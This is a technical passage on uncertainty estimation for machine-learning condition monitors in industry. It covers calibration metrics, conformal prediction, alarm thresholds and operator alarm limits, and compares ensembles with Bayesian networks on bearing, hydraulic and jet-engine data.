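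The practice is common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one gave no details. All but one reported results above 97%. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) cites an earlier comparison on the Case Western data in which accuracy was 95% with a split by load and 53% with a split by fault size, which puts different faulty bearings in the training and test sets.

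Leakage also distorts the uncertainty. A network that recognizes a recording gives confident, correct answers on it, so its entropy is probably lower there than on a new bearing. A threshold based on those values will be too low, and the detector will raise more false flags in service than in the test.

This affects two of the studies that supply thresholds for bearings. Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery*, cut the Case Western recordings into windows of 512 points, each starting 200 points after the previous one, and assigned 70% of them to training at random. Any test window of a known condition overlaps two windows on each side, and the chance that none of those four went into training is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. Zhou and colleagues used windows that did not overlap, but their test set contains 7,031 windows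 per condition. One recording provides 1,953, so the test set cannot consist only of whole recordings, and at least one recording per condition must have contributed to both training and test.

Rosa and colleagues point out that the Case Western data contains only one pair of healthy bearings. Most windows in a working plant come from healthy machines, so the false-flag rate depends mainly on how the detector behaves on healthy bearings that are new to it. This dataset cannot be used to estimate that rate.

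The remedy is to split the data so that the test set is new to the model in the same way as the data it will receive in service. If the monitor will run on replacement bearings, all recordings from one bearing should go in either the training set or the test set. Plants often don't record which bearing was in which machine, and Vieira and colleagues then suggest splitting by sensor location. For a virtual sensor on a single process, it is sensible to train on earlier months and test on later ones, ideally without dividing a production run between the two sets.

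A grouped split also shows how little independent data there is. One of Vieira and colleagues' test sets had up to 240 windows from only 24 signals, and windows from the same signal received very similar scores. They also found that adding bearings to the training set improved the results even when the total number of training samples stayed the same, an improvement that longer recordings of the same few bearings would not have given.

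### Measuring calibration

The basic tool is the reliability diagram. Engineers sort the test outputs into bins by stated confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the average confidence. A calibrated monitor produces points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one produces points below it. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, credit Guo and colleagues (2017) with popularizing these diagrams for modern neural networks, along with a summary figure called the expected calibration error (ECE):

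ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. As an invented example, suppose a gearbox monitor gives 1,000 diagnoses and technicians later check all of them.

| Confidence bin | Diagnoses | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 2.0 |
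| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 90% | 7 | 4.9 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 7.4 percentage points. The largest gap, the maximum calibration error, is 10 points. The monitor is overconfident in every bin, but the highest-confidence bin contributes most to the ECE because it holds most of the diagnoses.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and bins with few diagnoses give noisy estimates. With 100 independent diagnoses, the 55% in the top row has a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the gap. If the 100 windows came from ten recordings and windows from the same recording always got the same result, the standard error would be nearly 16 points.

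Proper scores avoid bins altogether. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is q and the monitor states p, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

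The second term doesn't depend on p, so the score is lowest when p = q. The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A monitor that gave the true condition a probability of 1% gets 4.6, and one that gave it 0.01% gets 9.2, but their Brier scores are almost the same.

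For virtual sensors and remaining-life predictors, interval coverage serves the same purpose as the reliability diagram. If a virtual sensor issues 200 intervals at the 90% level and 168 of them contain the laboratory value, the coverage is 84%, 6 percentage points too low. Coverage should be read together with interval width, because a sensor that always reported "between 0 and 100%" would have perfect coverage but provide no useful information.

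### Calibration is not the same as marking errors

A monitor can be calibrated on average without indicating which of its answers are wrong. Suppose two monitors each make 1,000 diagnoses and get 900 right.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 900 correct diagnoses | 90% | 99.9% |
| Confidence on the 100 wrong diagnoses | 90% | 99% |
| ECE, with one bin | 0 | 9.8 points |
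| Brier score for "this diagnosis is right" | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| Errors that a threshold can isolate | None | All |

Monitor A is perfectly calibrated but useless as an uncertainty detector. Monitor B is badly overconfident, but a threshold at 99.5% separates all its mistakes from its correct answers. An engineer who chose between them by calibration would therefore choose the wrong detector. Choosing by Brier score would give the same result, because the score combines calibration and ranking in one number, and Monitor A scores better overall.

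Real results show a milder version of the same gap between calibration and detection. The method that Ray and Srivastava propose had an ECE of 1 point on a standard set of photographs, compared with 4.4 to 10.2 for the other methods they tested. Its AUROC for detecting foreign images was 0.802, which means that in about one in five pairs of a familiar and a foreign image, it rated the familiar one as more suspicious.

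The risk-coverage curve measures ranking directly. The engineer sorts the labelled validation windows from least to most uncertain and accepts them in that order. At each step, coverage (unrelated to interval coverage) is the share of windows accepted so far, and risk is the error rate among them. For Monitor B, risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 90% and then rises to 10%. For Monitor A, risk is about 10% at every coverage because its confidence provides no useful order for accepting windows. The area under the curve summarises the result in one number, and a smaller area is better.

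Anomaly detectors also need to distinguish the probability of an anomaly from the uncertainty of the verdict. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, do this for autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce normal readings, so that a poorly reproduced reading signals a possible anomaly. They average the anomaly probability over the sampled networks to get p, then calculate the uncertainty as 4p(1 − p). The uncertainty is 1 at p = 50% but only 0.04 at p = 99%, so an alarm based on uncertainty alone would miss the most obvious anomalies. Yong and Brintrup use the uncertainty to decide which verdicts to reject, and they test it with the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining verdicts against the share rejected.

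### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for overconfidence divides each score z_c by a constant T before the softmax, using the same T for every class, as Guo and colleagues did for neural networks in 2017. The engineer chooses the T that gives the best logarithmic score on the calibration set. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. For example, T = 2 halves the scores, which takes the earlier gearbox example from 86.7% back to 66.5%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change, and fitting one constant takes little data.

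A single constant also has a limited effect. If Monitor B chooses between two conditions, T = 3 turns its 99.9% into 90.9% and its 99% into 82.2%. The average confidence is now 90%, which matches its accuracy, but each wrong diagnosis still has 82% confidence. The ranking of diagnoses by confidence has not changed, so the detector is no better or worse at isolating errors. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of some inputs, but T is not fitted for that purpose. Ray and Srivastava also cite work that found temperature scaling less well calibrated than its users had reported. The fitted T applies to conditions like those in the calibration set, and a change in the plant can undo the correction.

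### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns any model's outputs into intervals with guaranteed average coverage, without assuming that the model is correct. It requires a calibration set that the model did not train on. For a virtual sensor, the steps are:

1. Compute the absolute error on each of the n calibration samples.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
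4. For each new reading, report the estimate plus or minus q.

With 99 laboratory samples and a target coverage of 90%, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 2.4 percentage points and the sensor estimates 60% solids, the interval runs from 57.6% to 62.4%.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new error is the same kind of error as the calibration errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. This coverage holds even when the model is poor, although the intervals are then wide.

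"No different in kind" here means that the calibration samples and the new one are exchangeable, so shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent samples from an unchanging process are exchangeable, but samples from a plant that wears, drifts or changes feedstock are not, because their order matters. When the monitor moves to a new bearing, random windows from old recordings are not exchangeable with the new samples either.

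One conservative fix is to take a single window from each bearing, so each bearing counts as one sample. With only 24 bearings, a new bearing is equally likely to have any of 25 ranks, so a finite interval can guarantee at most 24/25, or 96%, coverage.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose a plant spends 95% of its time in steady operation, where the intervals have 92% coverage, and 5% in start-up, where they have 52%. Overall coverage meets a 90% target, but the intervals miss the true value nearly half the time during start-up, when operators may need them most. Engineers can calibrate start-up separately if they have enough samples from it.

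Classifiers use the same procedure with a different error, usually one minus the probability given to the true class. The output is a set of classes, and if q is 0.7, it contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. A set with two faults is a useful warning that the diagnosis is ambiguous. But if the network mislabels an unfamiliar fault with 99% confidence, the set contains only the wrong class.

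### Four ways to choose the threshold

Zhou and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on how to set an uncertainty threshold, and that most studies tune it on examples of unknown conditions. A plant often has no such examples. The table compares four rules for setting the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Quartile outlier | Upper quartile of uncertainty plus 1.5 times the interquartile range | Data from known conditions |
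| Best F1 score | Value that best separates known from unknown examples | Examples of the unknown |
| Risk-coverage target | Highest uncertainty that keeps the error rate of accepted windows below a target | Known conditions with correct labels |
| False-alarm budget | Uncertainty that normal operation exceeds only as often as operators can tolerate | A long record of normal operation |

The quartile rule treats a window as suspicious if its uncertainty would count as an outlier among known windows. It is easy to apply, but its false-flag rate depends on how the uncertainties are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 0.35% of known windows. Entropies usually pile up near zero with a long tail. For an exponential distribution, which has that shape, the rule would flag 4.8%. Jalayer and colleagues got false-flag rates of 10.3% with an ensemble of four networks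 of two different designs and 14.9% with a Bayesian network. The threshold can also vary greatly between versions of the same detector. For the ensemble, it was 0.0001 when they left healthy bearings out of training and 0.0098 when they left out inner-race faults.

Jalayer and colleagues introduced the F1 rule as an alternative. It picks the threshold that maximizes the F1 score on the validation set. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged windows that are unknown) and recall (the share of unknown windows caught), or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the mixed ensemble, the rule reduced false flags from 10.3% to 1.8% of known windows, but the share of unknown windows caught fell from 97.5% to 89.1%. They consider it the more practical choice because people have fewer false flags to check.

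That improvement depends on the validation set containing the same missing condition that the test later used, which a plant cannot arrange for a fault nobody has seen. In a separate test that used known signals with added noise as the unfamiliar inputs, the F1 threshold for the same ensemble was 0.4394 for strong Gaussian noise and 0.0021 for slight noise. The quartile threshold was 0.0024 in both cases because it never used the noisy examples. F1 also depends on how common the unknown examples are. Here they made up one window in six, far more than a plant would normally produce.

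Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a point on the risk-coverage curve. Their entropy threshold was 1.005 for a target error of 3% on known conditions and 0.325 for a target of 0.5%. These figures must be in bits, because one of their noise inputs had an entropy of 1.814, which is above the maximum for four classes in nats (1.386) but below the maximum in bits (2). Two equally likely conditions have an entropy of 1 bit, so the 3% threshold accepts a diagnosis split evenly between two faults. This is possible because the target applies to the average error over all accepted windows, most of which are easy. An engineer who uses this rule should also check the error rate of the windows just below the threshold.

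Zhou and colleagues argue that the risk target also limits the danger from unfamiliar inputs, since a higher threshold lets more of them through undetected. They are right about the effect of raising the threshold, but an error rate on known faults can't be used to estimate how many unknown ones the detector will miss.

A false-alarm budget depends on how many false flags the people receiving them can handle. If they can handle one a day from a monitor that makes 1,440 decisions a day, the threshold is the uncertainty that only one normal window in 1,440 exceeds. Because exceedances are so rare, an engineer needs about 28,800 normal windows, or 20 days of continuous operation, to see 20 of them, and more if they come in clusters. The record must also include start-ups, product changes and cleaning, or these will raise false flags in service and use up the budget. Setting the threshold this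 way requires no fault labels or examples of unknown conditions.

An alarm budget does not control the detection rate, so it works best together with a separate test. The engineer sets the threshold using data from normal operation, then withholds each known fault from training in turn and counts how many of that fault's data windows the detector catches. The withheld faults stand in for unknown ones and do not influence the threshold.

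### How many flags reach the operator

A monitor that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day. Suppose that one window in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, or about 1.4 a day, and that the mixed ensemble performs as well in the plant as it did in the test by Jalayer and colleagues. Its false-flag rate of 10.3% would then produce about 148 false flags a day.

| | Quartile rule | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
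| Unfamiliar windows caught | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| Known windows falsely flagged | 10.3% | 1.8% |
| True flags per day | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| False flags per day | 148 | 26 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 4.7% |

With the quartile rule, fewer than one flag in a hundred is real because unfamiliar windows are so rare. In the original test mix, where one window in six was unfamiliar, the same detection and false-flag rates would have made 65% of the flags real. For half of the flags to be real at the same detection rate, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of the measured value.

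Process plants already have published limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 (*Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, second edition, IEC, 2022), and Publication 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (fourth edition, EEMUA, 2024). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recognizes the British version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

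Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) reports the ISA-18.2 figures, under which an average of six alarms an hour (144 a day) is very likely to be acceptable and 12 an hour (288 a day) is the most an operator can manage. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) rates a sustained average of more than two alarms per ten minutes as poor. Emerson, an automation supplier, gives 432 alarms a day as a typical level at which a site should act.

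If every flag became an alarm, one monitor with the quartile rule would use up the 144 alarms a day considered acceptable, a limit that has to cover every pump, tank and valve in the operator's area. Two would exceed the manageable maximum of 288. With the F1 threshold, five monitors would produce about 130 false flags a day, leaving room for only about 14 ordinary alarms within the acceptable limit.

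Average alarm rates understate how many alarms operators may face during an upset. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the EEMUA guide recommends fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Unusual conditions could make many learned monitors uncertain at once, and ten monitors raising one alarm each would break that limit.

The limits are not precise. VanCamp, a voting member of the ISA-18.2 committee, writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that they come largely from the practical experience of the companies involved, and that more research on operator performance is needed to validate them. The danger of too many alarms is better established. HSE cites the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, where staff faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before it. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators get into the habit of ignoring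 alarms when the system performs poorly.

Under the principles in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should also have a defined response. "The bearing monitor is uncertain" qualifies only if the operator knows what to do, such as check a second instrument. Otherwise, the flag belongs in a log for the maintenance engineer, where 26 entries a day might be tolerable.

### Requiring several flags in a row

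A common way to reduce the alarm load is to raise an alarm only after the uncertainty has stayed above the threshold for several windows. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes such a rule for business processes, in which the system raises an alarm only after κ consecutive results above the threshold. The designer tunes κ and the threshold together.

The gain depends almost entirely on whether false flags are independent. If each normal window had a separate 10.3% chance of a flag, the chance of three in a row would be about 0.1%. In a real plant, the cause of a false flag, such as an unusual load or a warm day, usually lasts for more than one window. The last column of the table therefore assumes that a false flag has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of being followed by another, with the overall rate still at 10.3%. Each unbroken run of flags that is long enough counts as one alarm.

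| Flags required in a row | Added delay | False alarms per day, independent flags | False alarms per day, correlated flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 133 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 min | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 min | 1.4 | 19 |
| 5 | 4 min | 0.01 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 min | Almost none | 4 |
| 15 | 14 min | Almost none | 1.3 |

Correlation between flags reduces the number of alarms, because 148 flagged windows merge into 30 alarms, but it also removes most of the benefit of waiting before raising an alarm. With independent flags, a two-minute delay cuts false alarms to 1.4 a day, while correlated flags need a delay of about 14 minutes for the same result. An engineer can estimate which column applies to a particular plant by measuring the lengths of runs of flagged windows in a record of normal operation.

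Evidence from hospital monitors fits the slower decline. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive-care study in which a 14-second delay halved false alarms and a 19-second delay reduced alarms by 67%. In a trauma unit, a 2-second delay would have removed 25% of alarms and a 5-second delay 49%. These reductions are useful but much smaller than the tenfold drop per extra reading that independence would give. The percentages don't transfer to a plant, because patients differ from pumps.

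Overlapping windows make a persistence rule look stricter than it is. Any three consecutive windows used by Jalayer and colleagues share 112 data points, about 9 milliseconds of vibration. A single knock in that interval could affect all three windows and satisfy a three-in-a-row rule. Counting only windows that do not overlap is safer.

Longer waits and higher thresholds also cause missed detections. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) tests a monitor for new connections among five simulated signals. Each run involved 20 possible connections and 151 heavily overlapping windows, so even strict individual tests produced a false alarm in 90% of runs where nothing had changed. A higher threshold and a longer persistence requirement reduced this to 10%. Of 40 real changes, the monitor missed none at its loosest setting and 18 at its strictest.

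An engineer who scores each window separately can't see these trade-offs. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) instead scores sensor monitors by the first alarm on each sensor. An alarm before the fault begins counts as false, a faulty sensor with no alarm counts as missed, and the time from the start of the fault to the alarm is the detection delay. The engineer can then compare rules at the same missed-alarm rate to see how much delay each one needs to reach a given false-alarm rate.

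Scoring by event also changes the estimate of how many alarms are real. Suppose unfamiliar windows still make up one in 1,000, but come in 100-minute episodes, one every 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days. At 1.4 false alarms a day, the operator would receive about 97 false alarms for each real episode. The persistence rule makes the number of alarms manageable, but only about one in a hundred marks a real episode. If the unfamiliar windows were scattered one at a time, a three-in-a-row rule would miss nearly all of them.

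How long a plant can wait depends on how fast the hazard develops. Fourteen minutes makes little difference for a bearing that wears out over weeks, but it is far too long for a virtual sensor whose output reaches a controller every few seconds. An alarm can also switch on and off repeatedly when the uncertainty hovers near the threshold. VanCamp recommends two standard remedies, neither of which delays the first warning. An off-delay keeps the alarm active for a set time after the reading returns to normal, and a deadband requires the reading to fall clearly below the threshold before the alarm clears.

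## What condition-monitoring experiments found

The detection and false-flag rates used in the alarm estimates above come from one test rig at Case Western Reserve University, an electric motor with two bearings. Jalayer and colleagues used its recordings to compare dropout, a BNN and two ensembles. Other groups have run similar tests on a second bearing rig, a gearbox, a hydraulic system, a forging line and simulated jet engines. Most report that uncertainty is a useful warning, but several of the tests were easier than monitoring a plant would be.

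### Faults missing from training

The Case Western recordings cover six conditions: healthy, a damaged inner race, a damaged ball, and a damaged outer race with the damage in one of three positions. Jalayer and colleagues left one condition out of training, counted how many of its windows each detector flagged, and repeated this for all six. The dropout network and the BNN made ten passes per window, and each ensemble had four members. The members of the plain ensemble shared one design, while the mixed ensemble used two designs. With the quartile threshold, the detectors flagged these shares of the missing condition:

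| Missing condition | Dropout | BNN | Plain ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 41.4% | 41.0% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Inner race | 81.4% | 98.0% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Ball | 54.9% | 47.0% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Outer race, centred | 80.1% | 65.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Outer race, orthogonal | 81.8% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Outer race, opposite | 88.6% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Average | 71.4% | 70.4% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
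| Known windows falsely flagged, average | 9.0% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 10.3% |

The mixed ensemble caught more unknown windows than the BNN and raised fewer false flags. The BNN was also inconsistent, catching nearly all the inner-race faults but fewer than half of the ball faults, and an engineer can't know in advance which of these a new fault will resemble. The healthy row is artificial, since no plant would train a monitor without healthy data. Leaving it out changes little, raising the BNN's average to 76.2% and the mixed ensemble's to 97.6%. The mixed ensemble also did better with the F1 threshold, which the researchers tuned on windows of the missing condition. With that threshold, the BNN caught 61.0% of unknown windows and falsely flagged 8.3% of known ones.

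Zhou and colleagues tested a Bayesian neural network on University of Ottawa recordings of bearings whose speed changed during each recording. They ran each window through the network 100 times and used the entropy of the average output to measure uncertainty. The AUROC was 0.999 for telling random images from known conditions, and no random image was accepted as a known condition at any of the seven thresholds tested. The AUROC was 0.895 for the ball defect, which had been left out of training, so the known window looked more uncertain than the unknown one in about one pair in ten. The second figure is more useful because a new fault is far more likely in a plant than an image of pure noise.

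One of this network's training classes combined damage to the inner race, the outer race and a ball, so the ball defect was not completely new to it. That probably made the test harder, because a ball defect alone may look like a weaker version of the combined damage.

Both bearing tests were also too easy because the known windows came from recordings that had supplied training windows, while the windows with the missing fault came from new recordings. A detector could score well just by reacting to a new recording. Neither study tested a known fault on a bearing that was absent from training. If the detector flagged that too, it would be responding to the bearing and not to the fault. In a plant, nearly every window comes from a bearing that was absent from training, so the gap between known and unknown faults is probably narrower there than in these tests.

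The evidence on gears is thinner. When Sahoo and colleagues gave their BNN the eccentric gear on which the two conventional networks had disagreed, its confidence was low for all three labels, as it should have been. But they show this only in plots and give no threshold, detection rate or false-flag rate. They then added a root crack, surface wear and eccentricity to the training data one at a time, and each retrained network identified the newly added fault. A plant could also retrain its network after a flag, provided someone first opens the gearbox and identifies the fault.

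Existing Bayesian methods still have limited accuracy under unknown conditions, according to *An uncertainty decomposition-based automated out-of-distribution detection framework* (2025). Its method adjusts the weight of the Kullback-Leibler term during training, and the paper reports more precise uncertainty estimates on two datasets.

### Noise and failing sensors

Jalayer and colleagues also added artificial noise to 20% of the validation and test windows, using four kinds of noise at three strengths. They counted every noisy window as one the detector should flag. The results for Weibull noise, again with the quartile threshold, were as follows.

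| Windows | Flagged by the BNN | Flagged by the mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 82.8% | 100% |
| Medium noise | 48.5% | 74.3% |
| Slight noise | 22.5% | 59.0% |
| No added noise | 10.2% | 9.8% |

The "slight" noise still had about a third of the signal's power. At that level, the BNN flagged noisy windows only a little more than twice as often as clean ones. Tuning the threshold on noisy examples did not solve the problem. The F1 rule raised the share of noisy windows flagged to 42.4%, but the BNN then also flagged 29.4% of clean windows.

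A noisy window that went unflagged may be harmless, because the network may still have diagnosed the bearing correctly. A flag would then have been a nuisance. Counting the wrong diagnoses that went unflagged would have been more informative. The mixed ensemble also did not do better in every condition. Under slight impulse noise it caught 47.6% of noisy windows and the plain ensemble caught 69.0%, although the plain ensemble also flagged 19.1% of clean windows.

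Zhou and colleagues simulated four sensor faults by altering the vibration signal before turning it into an image. They compared entropy with several other measures, including the class-wise range. To compute this range, the software subtracts the lowest probability that the 100 passes gave each condition from the highest, then reports the largest difference. The table gives the AUROC for each measure.

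| Unfamiliar input | Entropy | Class-wise range |
|---|---|---|
| Ball defect | 0.895 | 0.865 |
| Constant offset | 0.905 | 0.953 |
| Rising trend | 0.862 | 0.915 |
| Amplified signal | 0.823 | 0.907 |
| Added noise | 0.999 | 0.994 |

Entropy was the best measure for the ball defect and the worst for three of the four sensor faults. Zhou and colleagues recommend the class-wise range as a compromise. A plant could also calculate both measures from the same 100 passes with almost no extra computation, but two thresholds would produce more false flags than one.

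The sensor faults were large. In the settings the paper gives, the offset was half the normal peak-to-peak range, the amplified signal was three times its correct size, and the added noise had a standard deviation equal to the peak-to-peak range. The trend developed within a segment of about 5 milliseconds. Real sensor drift can take months, and would look like a tiny constant offset in a segment that short. These results therefore provide little evidence about slow drift.

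Aleatoric uncertainty is meant to reflect noise in the data, but it does not always rise when the noise increases. In the gear experiment, it rose markedly once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below −25 dB, where the noise has more than 300 times the power of the signal. Yong, Fathy and Brintrup (2020), in *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments*, found no such rise when they added noise to a pressure sensor on a hydraulic test rig. They had expected one and could not explain its absence.

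The researchers mainly wanted to tell a failing machine from a failing sensor. They trained ten autoencoders on data from 17 sensors while the rig's cooler was healthy. Training pulled each autoencoder's weights towards a separate set of random values drawn from the prior, which makes the ensemble more closely resemble a set of posterior samples. They tested the ensemble on cycles with the cooler at 20% and 3% efficiency, and on healthy cycles with noise or an offset of 5 to 25% added to one sensor.

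The reconstruction error, the usual anomaly score, rose in both situations and could not separate them. In one example with the nearly failed cooler, the error hardly changed but both uncertainties rose clearly. With a noisy or drifting sensor, the autoencoders still produced roughly the normal signal, so the error rose quickly while the uncertainties stayed fairly low. The conditions formed separate clusters in a plot of the error and the two uncertainties.

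Yong and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and gave no error rate. As they partly acknowledge, the clusters may instead reflect the number of affected sensors, since a failing cooler affects many sensors at once but each artificial fault affected only one. That would still be useful, because readings from one channel are often not enough to tell a process change from an instrument fault, as Klymenko's tank example showed. Here the other 16 sensors supply the missing information.

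### Refusing uncertain verdicts

Uncertainty estimates can also be useful on familiar data, if the verdicts left after rejecting the most uncertain ones are more accurate than the full set. Yong and Brintrup tested this with autoencoders on the same hydraulic dataset and on data from a radial forging facility, where the task was to find defective parts. Their score is the geometric mean of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal cases passed. They averaged it over a range of rejection rates, giving more weight to low rates.

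| Method | Hydraulic rig, no refusal | Gain from refusal | Forging, no refusal | Gain from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single autoencoder | 85.2% | 2.9 points | 77.6% | 6.3 points |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.2% | 3.6 points | 78.0% | 6.5 points |
| Variational inference | 88.5% | 4.1 points | 76.5% | 6.7 points |
| Ensemble of ten | 93.5% | 3.2 points | 78.2% | 6.5 points |

Withholding uncertain predictions helped the single autoencoder almost as much as it helped the ensemble. The ensemble already had a big lead on the hydraulic rig when no predictions were withheld, so the extra networks mainly improved the predictions rather than the choice of which to withhold. Epistemic uncertainty, which a single network cannot supply, was also less useful for making that choice. Used alone, it gave average gains of 1.2 points on the hydraulic rig and 4.4 on the forging data, compared with 3.4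 and 6.2 for aleatoric uncertainty.

How the software converts a reconstruction error into a probability mattered more than the choice of Bayesian method. When the probability was the share of training errors smaller than the new error, refusal improved the score in only 41.5% of runs on the hydraulic data. That rose to 94.5% when Yong and Brintrup rescaled the probability to be zero for any error up to the training average.

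The gains in the table are somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported whichever error distribution scored best. A plant without labelled anomalies could not make that choice. The forging test set contained only seven defective parts, so detecting one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by about 14 percentage points. Refusal also made some results worse, for example with dropout on the hydraulic accumulator.

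Mostafavi and Friedmann, in *Bayesian convolutional neural network models for uncertainty-aware bearing fault detection*, argue against forcing a network to choose when its samples disagree. In one example, the outputs were around 50% for two different bearing conditions, and a majority vote would have hidden this from the operator. They suggest repeating the measurement or collecting more data in such cases. Their BNN classified 85.79% of test windows correctly by majority vote, even though pieces of the same recordings appeared in training. They do not report how much higher the accuracy would be on the confident windows alone, which an engineer would need to know to judge the advice.

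### Remaining life of simulated engines

The most careful comparison of methods concerns jet engines. In *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023) predicted how many flights an engine had left before failure. The data came from a NASA simulator that ran each engine to failure using recorded flight conditions. They trained on 33 engines and tested on 21 others. Every method used the same network design, and each type of network got the same number of tuning trials.

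Three of the methods were BNNs that differed mainly in how they drew random weights. The single network predicted noise but not epistemic uncertainty. In the table, the calibration gap is the root-mean-square difference between stated and observed frequencies. Lower is better for the error, the calibration gap and the logarithmic score.

| Method | Error (flights) | Predicted standard deviation (flights) | Calibration gap (points) | Logarithmic score |
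|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 8.16 | 10.68 | 6.3 | 2.37 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.47 | 11.28 | 7.1 | 2.40 |
| Single network | 8.28 | 8.73 | 4.9 | 2.52 |
| Radial BNN | 8.62 | 9.47 | 5.1 | 3.18 |
| BNN with local reparameterization | 8.55 | 9.03 | 7.6 | 4.55 |
| BNN with Flipout | 8.24 | 8.58 | 8.9 | 5.01 |

The methods had nearly the same prediction errors, and which one did best depends on the measure. The ensemble had the best logarithmic score, but this score penalizes overconfidence much more than excessive caution, and the ensemble's intervals were too wide. The single network had the smallest calibration gap and trained in 1.4 hours, compared with 20.6 hours for the Flipout BNN. When Basora and colleagues discarded the most uncertain predictions, the error on the rest fell by about the same amount for every method.

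The averages hide differences that would matter to a maintenance planner. The BNNs were well calibrated on short flights but far too confident on long ones, even though long flights made up 62% of the training data. Their calibration also worsened sharply near the end of an engine's life, when a wrong prediction has the worst consequences.

Three test engines wore out along paths outside the range of the training data. Predictions for them had large errors and some of the worst calibration, so a useful detector should have reported high uncertainty. Instead, every method reported slightly lower uncertainty for these engines than for the others. Part of this may be due to the comparison group, which appears to include engines with fan damage, the hardest type to predict. Those engines had the highest uncertainty, even in training. The uncertainty reflected how difficult an engine was to predict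 and gave no warning that an engine was unfamiliar.

Three engines don't give strong evidence about how often such failures occur. But these engines were a more realistic unknown than a missing fault class on a bearing rig, because they had the same components and sensors but were wearing out in a different way.

### Why ensembles tend to win

Ensembles plausibly have an advantage when a fault is missing from the training data. The data don't determine a network's output for that fault, so the predictions of separately trained networks can differ more than those of dropout or mean-field samples, which stay close to a single solution. The mixed ensemble on the Case Western data also used two network designs, which probably made its members' errors less alike.

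The size of the ensemble's lead is harder to interpret because only the last, dense layers of the BNN were Bayesian. Its earlier layers, which extract features from the vibration, had fixed weights. If they turn a ball fault into features that resemble a known fault, every sample of the later weights receives the same misleading features. Each ensemble member learned its own feature layers, so the members could disagree at that stage as well.

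The designs also differed in their first filters, which covered 64 data points and moved 16 at a time in the BNN, but covered three and moved one at a time in the plain ensemble. Jalayer and colleagues did not test a single network of the plain ensemble's design, so their results don't show how much of its success came from combining four networks. Zhou and colleagues made their feature layers Bayesian as well, but did not compare the result with an ensemble or report an AUROC for an ordinary network.

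The ensemble's lead mostly disappeared in the engine study, where every method used the same design. The 27-point gap between the mixed ensemble and the BNN therefore shouldn't be taken as the general difference between ensembles and BNNs. The engine study doesn't prove that the bearing result was an artefact, because estimating remaining life is a different task from flagging a new fault.

The mixed ensemble was also faster in service. It processed the whole test set in 5.5 seconds, compared with 15.3 for the BNN, because it needed four passes per window instead of ten. It took longer to train, at 640 seconds compared with 266, but this matters little if the plant seldom retrains.

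"Bayesian" also covers methods of very different quality. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports that most deep-learning work on remaining life that includes uncertainty relies on Monte Carlo dropout. For example, Ochella, Dinmohammadi and Shafiee (2024), in *Bayesian neural networks for uncertainty quantification in remaining useful life prediction*, use dropout for the network they call a BNN. None of the comparisons described here includes careful Markov chain sampling. The comparisons support choosing an ensemble over the approximate BNNs that engineers commonly use, but they don't show that an ensemble would outperform a BNN that approximated the true posterior more closely.

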